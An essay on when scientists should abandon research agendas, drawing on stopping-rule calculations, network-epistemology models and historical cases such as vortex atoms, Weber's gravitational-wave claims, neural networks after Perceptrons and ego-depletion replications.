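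Suppose the researcher can choose between the fast agenda and another with p = 0.5 and r = 0.1. The fast one starts at 10 per cent a year and the other at 5. After about five and a half years without a success, the fast agenda has also dropped to 5 per cent, and the researcher should begin to divide the time between them. Even if the fast agenda is sound, there is a one in three chance that it will have produced no success by then. A formula in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (2024), which analyses the choice between two uncertain projects, gives the same figure. A researcher who follows the best available rule will therefore set aside many sound agendas, at least for a while.

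The rule is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. Search theory, which grew out of the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War, has the same weakness. *On the true detection probability* (2023) explains that the standard optimal plan gives the best chance of detection at every moment, but only according to the searcher's own estimate of where the target is. A field with rival schools has several such estimates. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) shows that a plan built on one combined estimate can have a lower true chance of success than a combination of plans built on the separate estimates. This gives a funder some reason to let schools follow their own judgement instead of steering them all by a consensus forecast.

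### When a deadline matters

The argument about slices fails if an agenda becomes more promising as work on it proceeds. Imagine an agenda that needs six years of groundwork before it can produce anything. It has the usual even chance of being sound, and once the groundwork is done, a sound one succeeds at a rate of 1 a year. Its current chance of success today is zero, so a researcher who followed the simple rule would never start. Whether that is a mistake depends on the deadline:

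| Years until the deadline | Chance of success, all time on the fast agenda | Chance of success, all time on the groundwork agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 0% |
| 7 | 38% | 32% |
| 10 | 43% | 49% |

A researcher who learns that the deadline has moved from ten years to five should drop the groundwork agenda, even though it is no less likely to be sound. MIRI's leaders appealed to a deadline in 2020, and such an appeal can in principle justify stopping without any refutation. However, the decision depends on how much groundwork remains, not on the total. Researchers who had completed four of the six years of groundwork, with five years left before the deadline, would have a 48 per cent chance of success and should stay.

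Time spent on better tools raises the same problem. Nakai (1987), in *Continuous-Time Search Model with Improvements of Detection Rates*, considered a searcher who has a fixed amount of time and can use some of it to get better at detecting the target. The best policy is to make all the improvements first and then search until time runs out. The searcher finds nothing while making improvements, so an observer who judged the effort by its results would stop it before the search began.

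### From one researcher to a community

Researchers also learn from one another's failures. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) models players who can each use a safe method with a known return or a risky one that might be better. Economists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Until someone has a breakthrough, the players' belief in the risky method falls by the same law as the lone researcher's, but faster the more people are trying it.

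Suppose that the risky method, if good, is worth twice the safe one and has a breakthrough rate of 0.2 a year, and that players discount future returns at 5 per cent a year. By Keller and colleagues' formula, a lone player should keep trying until the probability that the method is good falls to one in six. Ten cooperating players should continue until it falls to about one in forty-two, because all ten would gain from a discovery. But if each acts in their own interest and all behave alike, they stop at one in six, as a lone player would. The group gives up too early because each player would rather someone else ran the next trial.

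Scientists do not usually share the rewards of a discovery evenly, and Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that competition for credit can help a field divide its work among methods. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everybody agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so every sensible chemist uses it, and they all fail if only model-building would have worked.

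Kitcher supposed that when n chemists use method i, it succeeds with probability pᵢ(1 − exp(−kn)). Here pᵢ is the highest probability of success the method can approach, and k measures how quickly it gets there as more chemists join. If at most one of two methods can work and N chemists are available, the community has the best chance of success when (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k of them use the first. With twenty chemists, p₁ = 0.6 for crystallography, p₂ = 0.3 for model building and k = 0.5, eleven should use crystallography and nine should build models. This gives the community an 89 per cent chance of success, compared with 60 per cent if they all use crystallography.

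Chemists who care only about winning a prize come close to this division without anyone directing them. If everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win the prize, each chemist's chance of winning is their method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. A method therefore becomes less attractive as more people use it, even if it is the better one. With the same numbers as before, fourteen prize-seekers settle on one method and six on the other, and the community's chance of success is 88 per cent.

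The result is worse when a method needs many people before it yields much, just as some agendas need years of groundwork. A chemist who abandons the popular method on their own achieves nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher's solution was a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once. In a small field, this gives a few people great influence over which agendas survive.

In the case of the fast and slow agendas, a researcher with no colleagues does better with the less likely one. Kitcher therefore went too far in claiming that it is rational for a truth-seeker to pursue a less likely theory only if they belong to a community.

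### Networks that give up together

Kitcher's chemists know the odds, but researchers in a young field have to learn them from results, including other people's. Zollman (2025) describes network epistemology as the study of how the structure of a social network affects the way people acquire, pass on and abandon beliefs. His 2007 paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gave the field one of its founding models. It starts with four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

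The new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes's rule each result multiplies the odds in the treatment's favour by two thirds. After all four researchers have heard both results, even the most hopeful gives the new treatment only a 0.46 probability of being better. All of them return to the old treatment, and since using it teaches them nothing about the new one, they never discover their mistake. The probability of two such results when the new treatment is better is 0.16. If the most hopeful researcher had heard only the result of their own trial, they would have put the probability at about 0.56 and run another trial.

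Zollman then simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In some groups the researchers sat in a circle and saw only their two neighbours' results, and in others everybody saw everything. The circles found the better method more often, but the fully connected groups reached an answer much sooner. When he tried every possible network of up to six people, those with fewer links were again slower and more reliable. In a sparse network, only some of the researchers saw a run of unlucky results, so somebody usually kept testing the better method.

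In a 2010 version, Zollman made agents uncertain about both methods. For each method, an agent starts with two numbers, a and b, and expects a success rate of a / (a + b). After s successes in n trials, the numbers become a + s and b + n − s. Sparse networks again did best. Agents who start with larger values of a and b need more evidence to change their minds, which let Zollman study stubbornness too.

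Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's 2007 model over a much wider range of settings. Zollman had given the two methods success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of the sparse network shrank to less than two percentage points when the better method's rate was 0.51, and vanished from 0.525 upwards. It also shrank as groups grew. With a hundred researchers and Zollman's success rates, the sparse network, a circle, settled on the better method every time and the fully connected group did so 99.12 per cent of the time, but the circle took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group 20. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sparse communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data per round and hardly any difference between the methods.

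Pre-paradigmatic fields tend to have few researchers and little data, so the narrow range may be the one that matters for them. The third condition, that the options differ only slightly in value, fits less well. A community that settles for 0.5 instead of 0.501 loses one success in a thousand trials, which hardly matters. But two young agendas can look equally promising because the evidence is poor, even when one is worth far more than the other. The simulations with small batches of data come closest to that situation, and Rosenstock and colleagues found a larger effect in them.

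### The case of stomach ulcers

Zollman's historical example was the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut). In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that does not show spiral bacteria well. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers. On Zollman's account, so many people read and believed Palmer's study that researchers dropped the right theory for about thirty years, although each of them had acted reasonably.

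Researchers had largely left the bacterial theory of ulcers before Palmer published. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. The search did not cover work in other languages and cannot show when the decline began. It is still strong evidence that Palmer's study was not the main cause of the decline, though the study may well have discouraged a revival.

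Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the decline. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Many doctors also came to blame stress, especially when ulcers spread among soldiers in the Second World War. The stopping rule would also have led most researchers to study acid instead of bacteria, since only the work on acid was producing treatments.

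Some researchers may still have had good reason to stay. Šešelja and Straßer had argued earlier that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s because its supporters could have answered each of the main objections. A 1940 study, which Palmer cited, had already pointed out the need for a silver stain. If they are right, the field abandoned the theory too early by the standards of the time, but for reasons that have little to do with how fast results spread.

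Losing this example weakens the network account because replacements are hard to find. Radomski and colleagues point out that a misleading study usually starts a controversy instead of ending one, and that a widely read study has more readers who might notice its errors. Zollman's simulated researchers cannot notice errors because they take every reported result at face value.

### Keeping an idea alive for long enough

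Limiting communication is an odd remedy for a shortage of evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer that agents keep testing both methods even when one looks worse, or that the community require more data before rejecting a method, so that everybody can use all the results. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents sometimes try the method they think is inferior. When they do so often enough, the fully connected group does better than the circle.

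Stubbornness can serve the same purpose, up to a point. In Zollman's 2010 simulations, very stubborn agents did best when they saw everyone's results, but stubborn agents who saw only a few results often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Philosophers use the term transient diversity when rival approaches last long enough for a fair test and then give way. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare several ways of producing it and warn that the same mechanisms do harm when they keep a community from agreeing on a theory that works. No arrangement is best in every case, but *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on networks, reports that groups do best when the effects of the network and its members' habits offset each other, for example when news travels fast but people do not simply copy the most successful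 colleague.

What researchers tell each other can also affect which theory they favour. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated agents who hold two theories of burning at once. In the older theory, burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and in the newer one they take up oxygen. In one simulation, half the agents saw only how much gas a burning substance absorbed, and half saw only how its weight changed. When the agents shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers went on preferring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

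More communication helped in this case, probably because these agents keep receiving evidence whatever they believe, whereas Zollman's agents learn about a method only while somebody is using it. Research agendas are mostly like Zollman's methods, because an agenda that nobody works on produces no results. Still, Hallgren and colleagues' finding suggests that when a group publishes results without saying how far it trusts its own approach, it is withholding information others could use.

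Advice from AI systems is a newer threat to diversity. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) models research as a long series of yes-or-no choices, in which the value of one choice can depend on others. An AI system that gave every team the same advice helped only if the part of the problem it handled was largely separate from the rest and teams used it in moderation. Otherwise the teams settled on the same approach too soon and did worse in the long run. Picking at random among several good recommendations also helped only when that part was largely separate, while advice fitted to each team's other choices helped with a much wider range of problems.

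### What simulations cannot show

Results like these can alert people to something that might happen in a real field. Rosenstock and colleagues think the results can seldom do more, because nobody knows which model, with which settings, matches a given community. They cite an experiment by Winter Mason and colleagues (2008) in which people searched for high payoffs, and less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was hard. But one such experiment cannot show whether a particular field has too many links or too few.

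The models are also sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. Michael Weisberg writes on the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* page that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's model, and in a similar one by Michael Strevens, and got qualitatively different behaviour. In 2009, Weisberg and Muldoon built their own simulation, in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) identified errors in that work in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, and argued that it had not established any benefit from dividing the labour.

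The stopping calculation, like the models of Kitcher and Zollman, assumes that everyone recognises a success when it happens. This is its most doubtful assumption for a pre-paradigmatic field. Kitcher explicitly assumes that any answer the chemists produce is recognisably right or wrong. Where schools disagree about what counts as progress, one may record a success in a year when another records none. Both can then apply Bayes's rule correctly and disagree more than before.

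## Three agendas dropped in the history of science

Scientists have often had to decide whether to drop an agenda without agreeing on what would count as success. Historians and sociologists have worked out who made a few of these decisions and what those people knew at the time.

### Atoms as rings in a fluid

In 1858 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz worked out how vortices behave in a frictionless fluid. He proved that a thin tube of spinning fluid must either close into a ring or end at the edge of the fluid, and that it can never appear or disappear. In January 1867 the Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait showed his friend William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, an apparatus that made smoke rings. Within weeks Kelvin proposed that atoms are vortex rings in a frictionless fluid that fills all space.

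*The Vortex Atom* (Kragh, 2002) recounts what attracted physicists to the idea that atoms were vortex rings in a fluid. A ring would last for ever without having to be infinitely hard. It could vibrate only in certain ways, which might explain why each element gives off light of particular colours. Sodium light has two yellow lines close together, so Kelvin suggested that a sodium atom might be two linked rings. James Clerk Maxwell admired the theory in 1875 because the laws of motion fixed everything once the fluid was moving, so its supporters could not save it by inventing a new force for each new phenomenon.

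Those laws also made it very hard to calculate anything. Tait thought that a full analysis of two rings colliding might occupy the best mathematicians in Europe for two or three generations. The physicist J. J. Thomson, who was not related to Kelvin, got further than most in a prize essay published in 1883. He asked how many equal, evenly spaced vortices can travel round a circle without the pattern breaking up. He supposed that each vortex starts slightly out of place and that the displacement changes with time t as exp(pt). If p is imaginary, the vortices only wobble, but if it is real, the pattern is unstable. He found that the pattern is stable with up to six vortices but not with seven. This seemed to fit chemistry, since he knew of no gas in which one atom held more than six others. But his scheme also implied that a nitrogen atom can hold only one hydrogen atom, whereas in ammonia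 it holds three.

Heat was a worse problem for the vortex theory of atoms. A vortex ring slows down as it gains energy, so the molecules of a gas should move more slowly as the gas gets hotter. Osborne Reynolds pointed out in 1883 that sound cannot travel faster than the molecules that carry it, and yet it travels faster in hot gas. The theory also lacked an explanation of gravitation. Tait had written in 1876 that physicists must reject it at once if anyone showed that it could not provide one, but nobody settled the question either way. The most serious attempt at an explanation, by William Hicks, used hollow, pulsating rings and implied that another kind of matter exists that repels ordinary matter.

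None of these problems refuted the theory, because supporters could always change the vortices. In 1896 the Irish physicist George FitzGerald went through the objections and proposed thicker rings, spherical vortices, worm-shaped vortices and a more complicated surrounding fluid. By then the theory "explained too much – and therefore too little", in Kragh's words, and had lost the rigidity that Maxwell admired.

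Supporters of the vortex atom theory left one at a time, mostly without saying so. Kelvin gave it up in about 1887, after trying for years to prove that vortex rings are stable and concluding that they are not. He explained this only in a footnote to a 1904 paper. J. J. Thomson's 1888 book on theoretical chemistry did not mention vortex atoms. In 1898 the American physicist Silas Holman printed letters from both men. Kelvin wrote that he abandoned the idea "with great regret". J. J. Thomson knew of no phenomenon that the theory was "manifestly incapable" of explaining, and he still regarded it as the goal. Both men had stopped developing the theory years before, although they disagreed about whether it might be true.

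Kragh calls this "abandonment by exhaustion" and judges that, by Lakatos's criteria, the theory began to degenerate soon after it was proposed. By that standard, thirty years looks far too long to keep working on it, but physicists had few better options. The rival theory of gases, with hard elastic molecules, also conflicted with measurements of how gases take up heat, and J. J. Thomson did not do his experiments on the electron until 1897. Kelvin and Thomson seem to have abandoned the theory at about the right time. Hicks probably kept at it too long, since in 1895, twelve years after Reynolds's objection, he still hoped that better mathematics would rescue it.

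Much of the work also survived as part of other research. Tait had classified knots hoping to classify atoms, and his results became part of a new branch of mathematics. J. J. Thomson reused his own stability calculations in 1904 for a model of the atom built from electrons.

### Weber's gravitational waves

Physicists had a more definite claim to judge when Joseph Weber, of the University of Maryland, announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts these waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Weber's detectors were large aluminium bars that would vibrate faintly as a wave passed. Heat and stray disturbances also make a bar vibrate, so he set up two bars far apart and counted the moments when both vibrations exceeded a chosen threshold. To estimate how many of these coincidences were accidental, he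 shifted one bar's record in time and counted again, because real waves would add coincidences only when the records were aligned.

*Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010) reports that Weber's extra coincidences were about a thousand times as frequent as calculations from Einstein's theory allowed. Six other experiments found none.

Harry Collins, a sociologist who did fieldwork among the physicists between 1972 and 1976, argued that six results against one were not decisive. A group that found nothing might have shown that there was nothing to find, or it might have built a poor detector. To know which, its members had to know whether their detector worked. But a working detector is one that responds to gravitational waves when they are there, so the group first had to know whether the waves were there, which was what the experiment was meant to find out. Collins called this circle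 the experimenters' regress. Scientists can usually avoid it because they know what success looks like. Collins had also studied physicists who were trying to copy a new type of laser, and Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, quotes his remark that there was "never any doubt about when one was working and when it was not".

Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, argues that the dispute ended when physicists, first Richard Garwin and then others, began to publish strong negative conclusions from ambiguous results. Weber's critics had also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors to check that they could pick them up. Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, points out that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by denying that such a pulse resembles a gravitational wave. Collins does not think that the critics behaved irrationally, only that the experiments alone did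 not force their conclusion.

Franklin thinks ordinary evidence had settled the matter by 1975. The critics exchanged data and computer programs and checked one another's results. They preferred a different analysis method from Weber's, but they also tried his on their own data and still found nothing. His method failed to pick up test pulses that theirs detected. When Weber suggested that a wave might release extra energy stored in the bar, Ronald Drever's group fed small pulses into their own bar for two months and saw no such effect. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between two detectors' records that were made four hours apart.

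Collins is right that Weber could have gone on arguing, as Duhem would have expected. But the programming error and the four-hour gap showed that something was wrong with Weber's analysis whether or not gravitational waves existed, so physicists had a way out of the circle. A method that finds simultaneous signals in records made four hours apart can find them where there are none. Franklin concedes that the case is unusual, because in most experiments nobody doubts that the test signal is a fair substitute for the real one. Young fields may face that doubt more often.

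Some critics also suspected Weber of choosing whichever threshold gave the best result. If someone tries ten independent thresholds on pure noise, the chance that at least one will show an excess of two standard deviations is about one in five. Weber answered in 1976 with counts for a range of thresholds, and several showed an excess of three standard deviations or more. Almost nobody replied. Franklin found that this paper and a follow-up letter were cited only seven times between 1977 and 1981. The silence was less unfair than it sounds, because in 1978 two physicists, Kafka and Schnupp, reported on an experiment as close to Weber's as they could make it. They had used a good approximation to his preferred method and seen no hint of a simultaneous signal.

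Physicists rejected Weber's claim but kept searching for gravitational waves, and some cited the dispute as a reason to build more sensitive detectors. *Shadowed by a sociologist* (Physics World, 2005), a review by someone who joined the search in 1973 expecting it to take a couple of years, credits Weber with starting it. In September 2015 the LIGO observatories in the United States, which use laser beams instead of bars, made the first detection that physicists generally accept. Those waves were far too weak for Weber's bars to register, so the discovery does not show that physicists rejected his claim too early. The case is a much better example of stopping too late, because Weber defended his claim until he died in 2000.

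Collins (2016) observes in *Gravitational Waves and Scientific Realism* that physicists can now judge a gravitational wave experiment by its outcome. The laser builders could judge their work this way from the start.

### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

A perceptron is a simple learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. After each wrong answer, a training rule raises or lowers the weights. The rule is certain to find weights that give the right answers if any exist, but whether they exist depends on the task.

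Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), answered it for many tasks in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The simplest example is "exclusive or", or XOR, in which the machine must output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The task then requires the following:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so θ ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
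- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

If w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ, their sum is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is not negative. This contradicts the last requirement, so no weights meet all the requirements and training cannot find any.

Rosenblatt's machines could overcome this limit because they could include a layer of fixed detectors between the inputs and the trained weights. One detector that responds only when both inputs are 1 is enough to solve XOR. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many inputs a detector must receive. They considered parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of n inputs are 1. XOR is parity with n = 2. They proved that computing parity requires at least one detector that receives all n inputs.

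To see why, suppose that each detector depends on at most m of the n inputs. Parity depends only on k, the number of inputs that are 1, so a machine that computes it must still be right after any shuffle of the inputs. The average of its weighted sum over all shuffles is a polynomial in k of degree at most m. This polynomial must be above the threshold when k is odd, but not when k is even. It therefore has to cross the threshold n times between k = 0 and k = n, which requires a degree of at least n. So m cannot be less than n. For a picture of 10,000 dots, some detector would have to depend on all 10,000, which defeats the purpose of building a judgement from many simple parts.

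The theorem applies to a single layer of detectors. A network with many layers can compute the parity of 10,000 inputs by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, and no unit needs more than two inputs. Each pair needs only three units. Unit A outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, unit B outputs 1 when both are, and an output unit outputs 1 when A minus B is more than a half.

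In 1969 researchers had no good way to train a multilayer network. When the output was wrong, they could not tell which hidden weights had caused the error, and because of the thresholds, a small change to a weight usually made no difference to the output. Minsky and Papert expected the extension to many layers to be sterile, but they had not proved this and presented it as an intuition for researchers to confirm or reject.

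Many people nevertheless came to consider the question settled. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. The accepted story was that Minsky and Papert had shown the approach to be a dead end. Olazaran attributes that story to the rise of symbolic AI, which programs a computer to manipulate symbols by rules, and to its proponents' need to justify their claim on resources. People rewrote the story after neural network research revived.

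Funders had begun to favour symbolic AI before *Perceptrons* came out. Communications of the ACM reports that the US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's laboratory and that the Navy and the Air Force supported Minsky's early work. But the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, had far more money to give. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* cites Marvin Denicoff, a Navy research official, on how much more the agency spent on symbolic AI than the Navy spent on Rosenblatt. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert retold the dispute as a parody of Snow White, in which an "artificial" sister wants Lord DARPA's money for herself and sends Minsky and Papert, as the huntsman, to kill her "natural" sister. Papert was hardly a neutral witness, but his tale places the quarrel over money in the early 1960s, several years before *Perceptrons*. Neural networks lost their best-known advocate when Rosenblatt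 died in 1971.

Olazaran argues more generally that the closure of a controversy produces one side's technical superiority, so that superiority cannot explain the closure. This claim is too strong for the theorems, which would have been true whoever received the money. It fits the guess about networks with many layers much better, because nobody had tested that guess thoroughly and it became harder to challenge as funding and students went elsewhere.

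The missing training method became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on back-propagation. They replaced each unit's sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight slightly changes the output. The chain rule of calculus then gives how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training procedure adjusts all the weights accordingly. Networks trained this way learned XOR and formed their own detectors. Paul Werbos had described the method in a 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed.

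Whether researchers dropped neural networks too early depends partly on what computers could do at the time. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an online essay, argues that networks could not have succeeded twenty years sooner because they need unaffordable amounts of silicon. This is surely right for large networks. The network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 took two graphics processors five or six days to train. Going by peak speeds, the fastest computer of 1969 would have needed more than a thousand years. But a network with as few as nine adjustable numbers can learn XOR, and a computer of 1969 could have trained it easily.

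Funders in 1970 were probably right to put most of their money into symbolic AI, which already had working programs, but they probably left too little for learning in networks with many layers. It was still an open question whether such networks could learn well, Minsky and Papert had themselves asked for an answer, and small experiments would have been cheap. In that limited sense, the field abandoned the agenda too early, although a few people, such as Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, kept working on it.

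Neural networks then fell out of favour again. Rif Saurous, a graduate student in Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT from 1997 to 2002, recalls that its learning theorists more or less explicitly rejected neural networks as the way forward. The laboratory got its best results from support vector machines, which separate two classes of data with the widest possible margin. Their training problem is convex, meaning that a solution no small change can improve is the best possible one. Yann LeCun, a leading neural network researcher, would visit and show impressive results, but Saurous and his colleagues lacked what he calls LeCun's "training taste" and could not get their own networks to train. They fell back on the view that convex methods were better because they had better theory and were easier to train. These two reasons seemed to support each other for about ten years, until faster hardware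 arrived.

This is also a case of the experimenters' regress, but here the original results were real. Poggio's students could not reproduce LeCun's results because they did not know how, whereas Weber's critics had no real effect to reproduce. The students could also check the results more easily than Weber's critics could, because anyone could score LeCun's networks on handwritten digits they had not seen in training, and both sides accepted that test. Support vector machines were a sensible choice for most of the laboratory's work, given the data and computers of the time, but LeCun's results were still a good reason for somebody to keep trying to reproduce them.

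### The cases people remember

Neural networks are now the standard example of an idea that scientists dropped too soon, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because dropped ideas get more attention when they return. Olazaran says he chose them because a controversy is "especially interesting" to a sociologist when the losing side reopens it decades later. The stomach ulcer story is famous for the same reason. By contrast, the vortex atom occupied more than a dozen British mathematicians and physicists in the late nineteenth century, but when Kragh wrote about it in 2002, no historian had covered most of its aspects.

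An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose scientists drop a hundred agendas, ten of them too early, and five of those ten later revive. If historians write about all five revivals but only two of the other ninety-five agendas, five of the seven published cases will be mistakes. A reader might conclude that scientists are wrong about 70 per cent of the time when they drop an agenda, although the true figure is 10 per cent.

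Scientists' own accounts do little to correct this. Kuhn, quoted by Olazaran, says that textbook writers rewrite the past after each scientific revolution, so that earlier scientists seem to have been working on today's problems. Such a history leaves out agendas that did not contribute to current research.

Historians could avoid much of the bias by choosing their cases before anyone knows how they will end. Collins did this with gravitational waves. The lecture slides *Tacit knowledge* reproduce a passage from 1975 in which he wrote that scientists might soon judge Weber's claims either "completely spurious" or "revolutionary", and that this made it a good time to write about them. To estimate how often scientists give up too early, someone would need many cases chosen this way, including all those that turned out to be dull.

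## What statistics on scientists show

In parts of psychology, research agendas may normally fade out. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, argued that researchers in the field's less exact areas, such as personality and social psychology, rarely refute a theory. They take it up with enthusiasm and apply it widely. When inconsistent results come in, supporters make excuses, and eventually people lose interest and study something else. Meehl attributed this to "baffled boredom".

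When Meehl was a student around 1940, nearly every psychology journal he opened had an article on "level of aspiration", meaning what people demand of themselves. By the 1970s, textbooks gave the idea a couple of sentences or left it out, although nobody had shown that it was wrong. His more recent example was the "risky shift", the claim that groups take bigger risks than individuals do. Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers on it from the 1960s and found that the original question was still open after ten years of work.

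Meehl relied on memory and a look through some textbooks, and at least one of his examples is doubtful. Research on the risky shift continued after being absorbed into the study of group polarisation, the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction its members already lean. Meehl was better at describing how theories fade than at predicting which ones would. He expected attachment theory and dissonance theory to fade in the same way, but both still have plenty of researchers nearly fifty years later.

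### Why weak tests let theories linger

Meehl listed twenty reasons why people are hard to study, but he also blamed the way psychologists test theories. Typically, a psychologist predicts that two things are related, collects data, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a relation at least as strong as the one observed. If that figure is below 5 per cent, the result is called "statistically significant" and is taken as support for the theory.

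This is a poor test if nearly everything is related to nearly everything else. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) describes a questionnaire that 57,000 Minnesota high school students filled in. Meehl and David Lykken compared 45 of its variables in all 990 pairs, and 92 per cent of the pairs had a statistically significant relation. Even the branch of the Lutheran church that students belonged to was related to whether they played a musical instrument. Meehl called this background of real but mostly uninteresting relations the crud factor.

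He then calculated how well a worthless theory would do. He assumed a typical correlation of 0.30 between two variables, and a psychologist who picks a theory and two variables at random and guesses the direction of the relation.

- The psychologist splits people into a high and a low half on the first variable. The averages of the two halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how much scores vary).
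- On the second variable, the expected gap is 0.30 × 1.6 = 0.48 standard deviations.
- With 37 people in each group, a typical number in the journals Meehl looked at, the gap is about 2.0 times its standard error. A significant result requires 1.65 times, and the chance of getting one is about 0.64.
- The guessed direction is right half the time, so the worthless theory succeeds with a probability of about 0.32.

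That is more than six times the 5 per cent that psychologists have in mind. Larger samples raise the rate further, and with 200 people in each group the worthless theory would succeed almost exactly half the time. Meehl (1967) had already pointed out that the opposite happens in physics, where better measurements make it harder for a false theory to pass because physicists predict particular values.

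The statistician Andrew Gelman says in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) that he had read the 1967 paper many times without noticing this point, although it is in italics in the first paragraph. He accepts Meehl's diagnosis but doubts that psychologists can copy physics, because too much goes on in a person's head for exact models to fit. He would rather they built the best model they could and replaced it when it failed. A reader objected that predicting a direction can be a fair test if the opposite result was a real possibility. This is partly right. With a large sample, a correct prediction can double the odds in favour of a theory, since a random guess would be correct half the time. Ten independent successes would be impressive, but psychologists seldom get ten in a row, and the crud factor makes it hard to know which of them are independent.

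As a remedy, Meehl argued in a second paper of 1990, *Appraising and Amending Theories*, that scientists may protect a theory's hard core, as Lakatos held, but only if the theory already has "money in the bank". A theory earns this credit by predicting things that would be a strange coincidence if it were false. A forecaster who says it will rain some time in April earns none, while one who correctly names the days and the number of inches earns a great deal. A theory can also earn credit for a near miss. Suppose one theory predicts a correlation between 0.20 and 0.30, another predicts only that it will be above zero, and the true figure is 0.35. The first theory has failed and the second has passed, but Meehl would give the first more credit because its prediction was much riskier and only slightly out.

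The rule is hard on new agendas, which have had no time to produce successful risky predictions. Applied strictly, it would require their supporters to give up after the first failed prediction. It suits theories that have been around for decades, because by then a lack of such successes is some evidence against them.

### Ego depletion after the failed replications

According to the theory of ego depletion, self-control draws on a limited supply, so people who have just resisted one temptation are worse at resisting the next. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined nearly two hundred published tests of the theory and estimated the effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

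Hagger then led a preregistered replication with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories, published in 2016. For seven and a half minutes, one group pressed a button whenever a word contained the letter "e". The other group did the same but had to hold back if the "e" was close to another vowel, which was supposed to use up self-control. On the next task, the groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021) used two other procedures with 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories and found a difference of 0.06, which was not statistically significant either. A third project, with 1,775 participants in 12 laboratories, found a statistically significant difference of 0.10.

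The effect sizes in these projects seem to agree more than the psychologist Adam Mastroianni implies in *Nothing ever dies. It merely becomes embarrassing* (2026), where he presents the projects as two failures and a success that leave the question open. The average effect size, weighted by the number of participants, is about 0.06. If that is the true effect, a person who has just used self-control will do worse than one who has not about 52 times in 100. A laboratory would need about 8,700 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The average is rough because the procedures differed, but in all three projects the effect was a small fraction of the 2010 estimate.

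A reader of Mastroianni's essay objects that looking for vowels for a few minutes is nothing like supervising rowdy children all day, and that mentally exhausted people obviously make more mistakes. That may well be true, but the experiments that made ego depletion famous also used short laboratory tasks. If such tasks are too mild to deplete anyone, those experiments are not evidence for the theory either.

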